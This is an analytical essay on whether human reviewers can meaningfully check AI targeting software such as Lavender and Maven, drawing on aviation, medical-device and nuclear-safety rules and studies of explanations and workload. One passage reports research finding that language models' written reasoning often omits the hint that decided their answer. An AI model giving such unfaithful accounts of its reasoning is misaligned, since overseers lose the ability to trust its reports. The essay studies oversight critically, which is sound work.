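When two aircraft are about to collide, aviation gives a machine's instructions priority over a person's. The machine, a collision-warning system called TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, Germany. A Swiss controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS told them to climb and the cargo crew to descend.

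The Russian copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. The cargo crew also descended, following TCAS. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller was the human check on the machine, but he had worse information than it did. He was working alone at two radar displays about ten feet apart, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and a visual conflict warning. He also told the Russian crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. The altitude he gave was out of date because his radar had not yet shown the cargo plane's descent.

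The rules had not settled whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS. The Russian aircraft's manual gave priority to the controller, while the DHL crew had trained to follow TCAS. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, concluded that the only acceptable procedure was to obey TCAS at once and then tell the controller. They accepted that the pilot should have the final say in principle, but wrote that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

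In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for civil aviation, required crews to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Only stall, wind shear and ground-proximity warnings rank higher, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). The change also followed a near miss over Japan in 2001 between two aircraft carrying 677 people. The captain of one, a Boeing 747, could see the other aircraft and judged it safer to keep descending than to climb as TCAS instructed.

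The rule from TCAS that applies to targeting is to give priority to the reviewer or the software, whichever has better information, and to settle this before an emergency. It doesn't follow that a reviewer should defer to targeting software, because an unnecessary TCAS climb usually means only a brief change of altitude, while obeying a wrong flag can kill someone. But a reviewer who has only the software's information has no better basis for a decision, so an army shouldn't count on that reviewer to catch the software's mistakes.

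An army could still let software stop a strike without letting it approve one. If the software warns that a flagged building appears on a list of schools or hospitals, the army could forbid the reviewer from overriding the warning on their own. A false warning would then delay an attack or cause the army to lose a target.

### When review cannot reach the limit

If measured catch rates are too low to keep errors within the limit, the army has to change what reaches the reviewer or what a flag can lead to. The table compares three such changes, assuming that reviewers catch half the wrong flags and reject 5% of the right ones. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

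| What reaches the reviewer | Flags shown | Wrong flags shown | Remaining error | Real targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 5.5% | 855 |
| Only flags above a higher threshold | 700 | 40 | 3.1% | 627 |
| Only flags from clear daylight images | 800 | 40 | 2.7% | 722 |
| Only flags that a separate source supports | 730 | 10 | 0.7% | 684 |

Raising the threshold is the simplest change, since it requires no new intelligence. The system then stops flagging people who only loosely resemble a target, but it still flags close lookalikes, who are the hardest for a reviewer to recognise as errors. The army needs to remeasure both the share of flags that are false and the share of false flags that reviewers catch, since reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

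Narrowing the class of targets helps when errors are concentrated in certain kinds of cases. In the example, dropping the night and bad-weather images removes 60 of the 100 wrong flags and only 140 of the 900 right ones. It also lowers the share of wrong flags that reviewers must catch to meet a 1% error limit from 91% to 81%. When the targets are people, the army could restrict the software to senior commanders, for whom analysts can build a separate case. The shorter list would leave more time to check each name, though rank by itself doesn't make identification reliable.

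Requiring corroboration before a flag appears is the only one of the three measures that brings the remaining error below 1% here. The calculation assumes that the separate source supports 80% of the right flags and 10% of the wrong ones. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If the source draws on the same phone records as the software and supports 60% of the wrong flags, the error remaining after review is 4.2%. The Israeli army's pre-war rule for Lavender also required corroboration.

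An army can also use flags only to decide where to collect more intelligence. After a flag, it might send a drone to look at a building or have an analyst find out who now carries a phone, but the flag could not enter the approval queue. The analyst would have to make the case for an attack without counting the flag as evidence. A wrong flag would then mostly result in wasted surveillance, though the people watched would still lose privacy. An analyst who knows why the drone was sent may also see what the flag led them to expect. This use suits Lavender-style scores best, because resemblance to known militants is a reasonable basis for looking more closely at someone but a poor basis for an attack.

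If none of these changes meets the limit, or the army can't spare the people and sensors to make them work, it should withdraw the system from targeting. Commanders will find that hard in a war, especially if the software supplies most of their targets. They are more likely to do it if they have written down beforehand the limit and the name of the person who must act when reviewers fail to meet it.

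### Must an army prove that review works first?

Ben Green argues for a stricter rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such tools and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Green thinks these policies do harm by making a flawed tool look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the person overseeing it.

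Green was writing about civilian government, but the argument fits targeting well. When an admiral says that humans make the final decision, listeners will probably assume that those humans catch most mistakes, but the statement would be true even if they caught none. The army could say that a person had reviewed the name even when B. had only rubber-stamped it.

The best reply is that analysts also make mistakes without software, as the Army analysts in the Maven comparison did. If an army must prove that reviewed software is safe but never has to test its analysts, it may keep a worse method just because that method is older.

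That reply is right to compare the two methods, and an army should test both on the same cases, with the same definition of a target. If the software does better, that is a reason to use it, but it doesn't show that the review catches anything. The reply also leaves out volume. At the pre-war pace that Kohavi gave for Gaza, 50 targets a year, analysts who were wrong 20% of the time would have made ten mistakes a year. At the machine's 100 targets a day, a remaining error of 5.5% would mean about 2,000 mistakes a year. The army would also find far more real targets, and may accept the extra mistakes for that reason, but it can't describe the result simply as fewer mistakes.

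An army can produce the evidence Green demands, though it takes a lot of work. It can test reviewers on old flags whose true status investigators have since established, without putting anyone at risk. If reviewers catch 95 of 100 wrong flags, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 89% to 98%, so the test doesn't establish that they meet the 91% needed for a 1% limit. If they catch 285 of 300, the interval runs from about 92% to 97%, which does establish it. If one flag in ten is wrong, finding those 300 means properly investigating about 3,000 flags.

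Few armies will have done that work before a war begins. Until they have, it is prudent to assume a catch rate of zero, so the flags must meet the limit before a reviewer sees them. A commander who can't wait for the full test could start with images of vehicles, because investigators can usually establish what a vehicle was much faster than they can establish whether a man belonged to an armed group.

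## Supervising a system whose basis is hidden

A reviewer who can't see why the software flagged a man can still catch a mistake if there is other evidence to judge the flag by. Without it, the reviewer is relying on the software's past accuracy, not checking the flag. An army's options for addressing this depend on why the basis is hidden.

### Why the reviewer can't see it

Machine-learning software may combine thousands of weak signals into one score, and the engineers who trained it may be able to describe how they trained it but not explain why one man scored 87. An army could switch to a simpler model with a few visible factors, which might be less accurate, or add a second program that estimates which factors most affected a score.

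In other cases the basis is readable but secret. The reviewer may lack the clearance to read an informant's report, or an ally may pass on a target without its sources. The Australian commander in The Cove's scenario was in this position. Better software won't solve this problem, but the owner of the source can let a cleared officer read the material on the reviewer's behalf, or answer narrow questions that expose nobody: how old the report is, whether its author saw the man or only heard about him, and whether the same report went into the software. The last question matters most, because if one informant's report reaches the reviewer through both the software's score and the ally's file, it will look like two sources agreeing.

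The easiest problem to fix is an interface that shows only a score when the system also holds the information behind it. One person in the chain can also see the basis for a flag when the next person cannot, as was reportedly the case with Israeli analysts and their senior commanders.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, adds that if nobody can trace a recommendation back through the system, investigators can't establish after a strike why a man died or who should answer for it. Keeping a copy of what the reviewer saw would at least preserve that part of the record.

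Reviewers could not settle most cases about people even if they saw the full basis for each identification, because facts such as a change of phone could be true of a fighter or of his neighbour.

### Three ways to supervise

A reviewer can re-decide the case by judging the target from evidence the system did not use. A reviewer can also check the system's stated reasons by testing whether the facts behind the flag are true and whether they support it. Or the reviewer can rely on the system's track record and approve a flag because enough earlier flags were right.

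These methods find different errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong. Thirty of the wrong flags rest on a false fact, such as a phone number registered to the wrong man. Another 60 rest on true facts that have an innocent explanation. The last ten come from a false report that has also reached the reviewer's other source. The numbers are invented, but each kind of error is realistic.

| Method | What it can find | What it can't find | Most it could catch of the 100 | Remaining error at best |
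|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-deciding from independent evidence | Any wrong flag that the new evidence contradicts | Errors that the new evidence shares with the system | 90 | 1.1% |
| Checking the stated reasons | False or outdated facts | True facts that point to the wrong conclusion | 30 | 7.2% |
| Relying on the track record | Software that is too inaccurate overall or in certain conditions | Any particular wrong flag | 0 | 10% |

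Real reviewers will do worse than the reviewer in the last two columns, who is assumed to find everything the method can reveal and never reject a correct flag.

A track record still helps whoever decides whether to use the software, for which targets and at what threshold, but a reviewer can't use it to identify which 100 of the 1,000 flags are wrong.

A hidden basis matters much less when the reviewer re-decides the case from separate evidence. If observers have watched a man load rockets onto a truck, the reviewer doesn't need to know why the software flagged him. But somebody has to collect that evidence, and for thousands of supposed junior fighters it may not exist.

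RUSI's analysis holds that analysts must understand how and why a model produced a target, and with what certainty, and that they should confirm the identification through other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. A very complex model may be impossible for any analyst to understand in this way. Confirming the identification is more achievable, provided the phone signals aren't the ones that produced the model's score.

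### The American test for medical software

Regulators have had to decide how much of the basis for medical software's advice a doctor must be able to see. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, American software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support the professional's decision rather than direct it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

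The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to meet the last condition in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) isn't binding, and a developer may choose another way to make independent review possible. It recommends disclosing:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs about a patient, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be;
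- in plain language, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits this patient;
- the facts about the individual patient that matter to the recommendation, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The developer must provide this explanation even if the software is highly complex or a trade secret. The guidance also warns against giving the user too much detail and suggests putting the information that matters most to the decision first.

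One of the FDA's examples closely resembles a score for a named man. The software reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The purpose and users are clear, the decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the training and time to assess the studies. The software still fails the FDA's test because the doctor doesn't learn which parts of the record it used, whether the developers kept the validation data separate from the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. A large training set and a summary of good performance don't make up for those gaps.

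The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent review condition, even if its basis is disclosed, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review that basis. It adds that people rely more on automated suggestions when they must act quickly. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under the condition about supporting a decision, but still considers it under independent review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it fails the review condition and stays under FDA oversight.

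A 20-second review of a Lavender name fails this standard because the reviewer cannot see the basis for the name and would not have time to study it. A review of a launcher that is about to fire also fails for lack of time, even if the image on the screen is perfectly clear. Software that draws boxes on images would not qualify for the lighter treatment, because of the separate condition about images.

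Medical software that fails the test can still be used, but it stays under the FDA's oversight as a device, so the case for using it no longer depends on the doctor's ability to review the recommendation. An army could adopt almost the same rule. If its reviewers can't examine the basis of a flag in the time they have, it should test the software as though nobody were reviewing the flags.

The test is incomplete because it covers only whether a doctor could review the basis, and a doctor who could may not bother. A doctor also usually has the patient at hand and can ask questions, repeat a blood test or wait a day. A targeting reviewer who sees a full list of reasons but cannot investigate them is worse off than a doctor with the same list.

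### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some bioethicists argue that it is a mistake to demand explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain how lithium steadies mood. Patients benefited because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false.

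Another part of the argument is that human experts are hard to read too. A doctor can give a reason for a diagnosis afterwards, but that reason may not be what produced it. If a hospital rejects a more accurate system for one it can explain, the extra mistakes will harm some patients. On this view, the right safeguard is to test a system on the exact task it will perform, compare it with the alternatives, forbid other uses and keep checking its accuracy.

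Defenders of explanation often cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and ranked those with asthma as lower risk than others. The records supported this ranking, but only because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Using the ranking to decide who could go without intensive care would have endangered asthmatics. People noticed the problem because they could see how a model used asthma in its predictions.

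The other side replies that the model accurately predicted who dies under normal care, which was the question its data could answer, and that the mistake was using it for something else. That reply is fair, but it counts against scores like Lavender's, which could measure very accurately how closely a man resembles known militants without establishing whether he fights.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because drug trials follow patients to find out what happened to them, while armies often don't follow up on their strikes. RUSI notes +972's claim that the Israeli army stopped carrying out damage assessments after strikes on junior militants. An army that doesn't find out whom it killed can't build the track record this argument depends on.

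The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes lithium accepts some risk in the hope of getting better, so good average results are a reason to offer each patient the drug. A man whom the software has wrongly flagged gains nothing from its accuracy on everyone else, and the law requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that he is a lawful target, however accurate the software is on average.

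*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Similarly, an army can reasonably let software that nobody can explain suggest where to look, but it needs evidence about the particular target to approve an attack. An explanation of the software is only one possible way to get that evidence, and often a poor one.

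### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Andersin warns that commanders may decide without enough information unless the system explains its recommendations. In most experiments, however, explanations have made people more willing to accept advice without making them much better at spotting bad advice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

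On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and even explanations written by experts did not reliably improve accuracy. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance on its mistakes by 5%, though most of those mistakes were ones people could easily spot on their own.

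Wrong advice with an explanation can also be worse than no advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements and explained them. In a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the most important ingredient, so its advice was wrong.

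In those cases, people working without the AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice and explanation did so 8% of the time. People could have noticed the error, because the starchiest food on the plate was missing from the AI's list. Designs that pushed people to think harder, for example by making them wait 30 seconds for the advice, raised the figure to 27%, still well below the result without AI. Every version with advice also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from each.

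*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If reviewers behaved this way with 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, explanations would lead them to approve about 42 more real targets and two more wrong ones. The share of approved targets that were wrong would fall only from 8.7% to 8.5%. An army might want the extra targets, but it shouldn't describe the explanations as a safeguard.

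*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people with and without AI experience abandoned correct choices when the AI then suggested wrong ones, but the most misleading explanation format differed between the groups. Among people without experience, written explanations led to the most switching, at 73.3%. Among those with experience, bar charts did, at 59.0%. An army should therefore test its display on the staff who will use it, and include wrongly flagged targets in the test.

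Explanations do help in some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will accept the answer without checking it. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes, but reduced it in harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check, and when correct answers earned them more money.

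By this account, an arrow pointing to the launch rail on a supposed missile launcher should help, because the reviewer can check in seconds whether the rail is really a ladder. A reason such as "frequent contact with known militants" takes hours to investigate, so reviewers with a long queue will mostly read it without checking it.

Giving people the evidence itself looks more promising. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people judge whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents the AI had used. Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they opened the documents less often when the screen also showed a written explanation. In the same way, a summary of the intelligence could make a reviewer feel that opening the file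 is unnecessary.

In a pilot for that study, the researchers asked people whether the claim was true and gave them as long as they liked. People tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. Because the study was about AI advice, the researchers then changed the question and set a time limit. For targeting, reviewers should behave as people did in the pilot, so it is better to ask them "Is this man a fighter?" than "Do you accept this recommendation?"

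### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models make this problem harder because they can produce a fluent reason for anything. Maven has included one since late 2024, so a model may have written the rationale beside a flag, and that rationale may not describe how the system chose the target.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only about 25% of those cases, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. But the experiment shows that sensible-looking reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

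A reviewer can still check the factual claims in such a text, for example that the man attended a meeting on 4 May. A false claim is a good reason to stop. The reviewer shouldn't infer that a true claim explains the flag, or that the text would have mentioned any weakness in the case.

Engineers can test the explanations before reviewers depend on them. If an explanation attributes a score of 87 to three phone changes, the engineers can delete those changes from the data and run the software again. If the score stays at 87, something else was enough to produce it. They should repeat this on many flags, including known mistakes, because one faithful explanation doesn't show that others are faithful.

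### One flag, reviewed twice

Suppose that software flags a man with a score of 87 because his phone exchanged 44 calls with known fighters over the past year. Until 3 March, the phone belonged to his cousin, who is a fighter. The cousin then gave it to the man, who drives a bakery van, but the software doesn't register the change of owner.

In the first review, the screen shows a name, the score and a recent call. The reviewer listens for a man's voice, as B. reportedly did with Lavender's names. The reviewer hears the driver's voice and approves the strike. The reviewer can't detect the mistake from the score either, because the phone's mistaken history made the score high.

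In the second review, the reviewer opens the 44 calls and checks who was carrying the phone on each date. Forty-one of them took place before 3 March. Until then the phone was at the cousin's house overnight, and since then it has been at the driver's. The voice on the recordings changes on the same date. The first reviewer could also have discovered this by comparing the recent call with one from January.

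This history doesn't clear the driver, since fighters also pass phones to other fighters. The reviewer therefore asks for sightings of the man himself. A drone that follows the phone will find whoever is carrying it, so observers have to recognise the driver another way, such as by his face, and report what he does.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much each step adds. Out of 1,000 flags, 900 correctly identify fighters, all of them men, and 100 are wrong. Of the wrong flags, 30 are for women and 70 are for men. For 18 of the 900 fighters (2%) and 28 of the 70 men flagged by mistake (40%), most of the suspicious calls date from an earlier owner of the phone. When observers then watch these 46 men, they see 12 of the 18 fighters doing something military and mistakenly report military activity for one of the 28 others.

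| What the reviewer knows | Real fighters | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the software flagged someone | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| The voice is a man's | 900 | 70 | 7% |
| Most of the calls were made by an earlier owner of the phone | 18 | 28 | 61% |
| After that, observers report military activity | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| After that, observers report none | 6 | 27 | 82% |

A flag that seemed probably right is probably wrong once the reviewer knows the phone's history. If observers then see nothing military, the reviewer should reject the flag, although rejecting all such flags will spare six fighters in this example. If they report something military, one flag in 13 is still wrong, which is slightly worse than after the voice check alone. The phone evidence is now so weak that the case depends almost entirely on one sighting, so a careful reviewer would want another from different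 observers.

A clean phone history isn't enough for approval either. Of the 924 men whose calls were their own, 42 (4.5%) are still wrongly flagged. Some may be relatives or civil defence workers who had ordinary reasons to speak to fighters. The reviewer therefore also needs the separate sightings for men with clean phone histories.

### The minimum a reviewer must see

For each flag, whoever runs the review should put the following in front of the reviewer:

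- What the flag claims, in terms that the law recognises. "Affiliated with the group" is too vague if the reviewer has to decide whether a man fights for it.
- The main facts behind the flag, with the date and type of source for each, and a note of anything missing or out of date. The reviewer should be able to open the original recording, image or report, not just a summary.
- For a person, what connects the name to the phone, face or address that the software followed, and who was using the phone on the dates that matter.
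- For a building or vehicle, the image itself, the date it was taken and recent evidence of how people are using the object now.
- At least one piece of evidence that the software did not use and that could have shown the flag to be wrong, with enough about its origin to rule out a shared source.
- Evidence that points the other way, including searches that found nothing. If observers watched a man for ten days and saw him only deliver bread, the reviewer must know about all ten days.
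- For secret or allied sources, the age and type of each source, whether it also fed the software, and the name of a cleared person who has read the material and can answer questions before the decision.
- A choice marked "cannot tell", which blocks approval and sends the flag back for more intelligence. The reviewer should use it whenever any of the items above is missing.

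## Setting review time and workload

Reviewers can use the evidence in a file only if they have time to read it. In nuclear power, a safety analysis may count on an operator's action only if the operator has more than enough time to complete it. Applying the same rule to targeting would limit how many flags a team could accept in a day.

### The nuclear time rule

The rule appears in an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its first edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set time tests that a plant design had to pass before its safety analysis could rely on an operator's action. If the design failed, the designers had to assign the action to an automatic protection system or change the plant. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate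 and track the times.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described how to make the case for one kind of action. American plants must be able to shut down safely after a fire, and one way to ensure this is to put a three-hour fire barrier between duplicate sets of equipment. Some older plants have asked to rely instead on a person who goes to a valve and turns it by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) tells its staff how to judge these requests. In effect, the person replaces a wall, so the plant has to show that the person will get there in time:

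time available ≥ time to diagnose the problem + time to carry out the action + extra time for uncertainty

The time available runs from the first sign that someone must act until the point when harm would occur if no one did. Diagnosis includes deciding to act. Carrying out the action includes fetching tools, walking to the valve and checking that it moved.

The extra time is there because a real fire is harder to handle than a drill. The fire may spread faster than the analysis assumed, smoke may fill the corridor, or the handwheel may be stiff. Crews also differ in strength, memory and how they react to pressure, and the NRC wants enough time for someone to recover from a first mistake. It calls an action feasible if a crew can do it in time at all, even once in three attempts. A reliable action must succeed consistently across different crews and conditions.

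A short analysis may be enough for a simple task when several hours are available. When a complicated task must be done in tens of minutes at most, the NRC expects a much more rigorous analysis and accepts that its method may be unable to justify the action.

Timing each action separately can miss problems that arise when a crew has to do everything at once. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing human factors, therefore calls for evidence that the "integrated system adequately supports plant personnel", which means testing the crew, screens, alarms and procedures together. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale control room simulator for this kind of work, and its studies have included real-time runs of a turbine start-up and a leaking steam generator tube.

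American nuclear regulators never imposed one time limit for all safety-related operator actions. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency considered a general time criterion from 1978 and eventually closed the question without adding requirements, because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern. An early report to the NRC also found virtually no objective data on how operators behave in severe accidents, partly because there had been so few. An army can collect data on target reviews more easily, because the software can record how long each review takes.

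### Timing one flag

Suppose the system flags a man, and the reviewer has to complete every step described in the last section. The times below are invented. The first column gives the average time from a trial in a quiet room, and the second gives the extra time needed on a busy night shift.

| Step | Quiet trial (minutes) | Added on a busy shift (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file and read what the flag claims | 2 | 1 |
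| Check the man's identity and who held the phone | 5 | 2 |
| Look for evidence that the software did not use | 7 | 4 |
| Check how recent the data are | 2 | 1 |
| Consult a lawyer or another analyst | 2 | 2 |
| Decide | 1 | 0 |
| Record the decision and the reasons | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

The 30 minutes are for finding evidence the army already has. If judging a flag would require watching the man for several days, the reviewer should mark it "cannot tell" and move on to the next one.

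Looking for independent evidence takes 11 of the 30 minutes. Cutting this step is the obvious way to save time, but a bill in Congress would forbid it. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three House members introduced the bill in July and that it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. At 1,000 flags a day, this step would take 183 hours of work. If a law requires the check without providing the staff to do it, people could easily end up marking it as done without doing it.

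An army has to measure review times with the people who will do the job, on the equipment they will use, over a whole shift. The trial should include a full queue, a failed data link and a commander on the phone asking for targets. Shoker and Dorsey point out that current tests of AI models don't measure how operators gradually lose their skills, so the army should repeat the trial from time to time. It should also time only the reviews that reached the right answer, because quick approvals of wrong flags would make the job look faster than it is.

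Average review time is the right figure for working out how many staff a team needs. But many reviews will take longer than average, so it is unsuitable for a target that will be gone in half an hour. If 19 in 20 correct reviews finish within 50 minutes, 50 minutes is a more sensible estimate of the time a single flag needs.

### How many flags a team can accept

Reviewing 1,000 flags takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 500 hours at 30 minutes each. Suppose a reviewer can spend six hours of a shift examining flags and needs the rest for breaks and handovers (airports also limit how long baggage screeners work without a break). Reviewing all 1,000 in one shift would then take one person at 20 seconds per flag, or 84 people at 30 minutes per flag.

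Armies rarely start from this sum. They have a certain number of staff, the software produces a certain number of flags, and dividing one by the other sets the review time. Twenty reviewers working six hours each have 120 hours a day between them:

| Flags a day | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes |
| 240 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes |
| 5,000 | 86 seconds |
| 21,600 | 20 seconds |

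An army can end up with 86-second reviews without anyone ordering them if it installs faster target identification software, keeps the same staff and expects them to clear the queue by morning.

To avoid this, it can turn the sum round:

largest number of flags a day = reviewers × hours each spends reviewing ÷ average hours per flag

For this team that is 20 × 6 ÷ 0.5, or 240 flags. The safe limit is lower, because flags arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. In the standard queueing model with one reviewer and random arrivals, a flag waits an average of 2.8 hours if reviews fill 85% of the reviewer's time, and 9.5 hours if they fill 95%. A team of 20 sharing one queue has much shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as the team nears full capacity. Planning for 85% would lower the limit to 204 flags.

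The limit means approving far fewer real targets, which a commander who thinks each one is dangerous will find hard to accept. Suppose the 20 reviewers take all 1,000 flags, and seven minutes per flag is enough to check the stated facts but not to find independent evidence. With the last section's best-case figures, they would approve 900 real targets and 70 wrong ones. If they reviewed 240 typical flags properly, they would approve 216 real targets and two or three wrong ones. The army would avoid about 68 wrong approvals a day but approve 684 fewer real targets.

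More reviewers would remove most of the dilemma, and the number needed is realistic for a large military. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that American forces used AI to hit 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. That is 500 a day, which would take 42 people to review at 30 minutes each. The real number would be higher, because reviewers also have to check the flags they end up rejecting, and any target could need more than half an hour. But a force that can deliver 500 munitions a day could plausibly find and train a few dozen more analysts if it starts before the war.

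If a unit doesn't have enough reviewers to check every flag, it has to keep the extra flags out of the queue by raising the threshold or narrowing the kinds of target the software looks for. Any flag that nobody reaches should expire without approval. A shortage of review time doesn't justify automating approval, though it might justify automating an operator's action in a nuclear plant. In *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts under short-term stress and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. Targeting software that gets one flag in ten wrong offers no such improvement. Automatic protection in a reactor is also meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and the closest equivalent in targeting is to hold fire.

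### Planned strikes, fleeting targets and incoming missiles

To apply the nuclear definition of available time, an army must identify the harm that delay would cause. In a planned strike on a man who lives at a known address, delay may cause no harm for days, however long the review queue is.

A 30-minute review takes too long for a fleeting target, so most of the work has to come first. A missile launcher may leave its hiding place for only ten minutes, or a commander may get into a car. In the Australian scenario in The Cove, the commander has 90 seconds, but an allied cell has already spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits. Ninety seconds can be enough to confirm that this is the same man and that no children have joined him, but not to find out whether he should have been on the list. A sensible rule would allow the short review only if a reviewer has already completed the long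 one within a set number of days.

This rule works badly for a launcher that nobody has seen before. The reviewer then has to judge the image on the spot, and the army should allow this only for objects that its reviewers have shown they can recognise in the time available. That excludes any target presented only as a name with a score.

The Cove proposes that Australia publish a matrix that sets a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo (deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive) and role of the AI. The proposal leaves the cells empty, and review times would be useful entries.

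Crews defending against incoming missiles have only seconds to act, and waiting can kill them. The nuclear answer does apply here. If people can't act in time, the army should automate the response and test the system as if nobody were supervising it. People can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode and which parts of the sky it covers. Those limits matter, given that Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

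The case for speed is strongest in constrained air defence, and armies shouldn't apply it to everything else. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that faster processing has military value but warns about extending autonomous targeting from constrained air defence to ground operations and cities.

### The dispute over speed

The shortage of time came up in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the witnesses' warning that human approval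 may not be enough to ensure control. According to a Russian summary, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), the article concluded that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

Authority over the workload gets less attention than it should. A reviewer who is officially allowed 30 minutes for a review, but has to explain to a colonel why the queue is growing, cannot count on using all of it. Someone on the team must be able to stop new flags from coming in without asking the people who want the targets.

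Commanders have a serious argument for faster review. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that AI tools allowed "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A slow review can also lead to deaths if it gives an enemy launcher time to fire. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some of that information could presumably have cleared people as well as incriminated them.

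But both men are describing how long it takes to process information, and software can speed that up without shortening the review. If a search drops from two days to ten seconds, the army can add a 30-minute review and still finish almost two days sooner. It could also move the analysts who used to search into checking. The gain disappears only if the army uses all the saved time to produce more targets.

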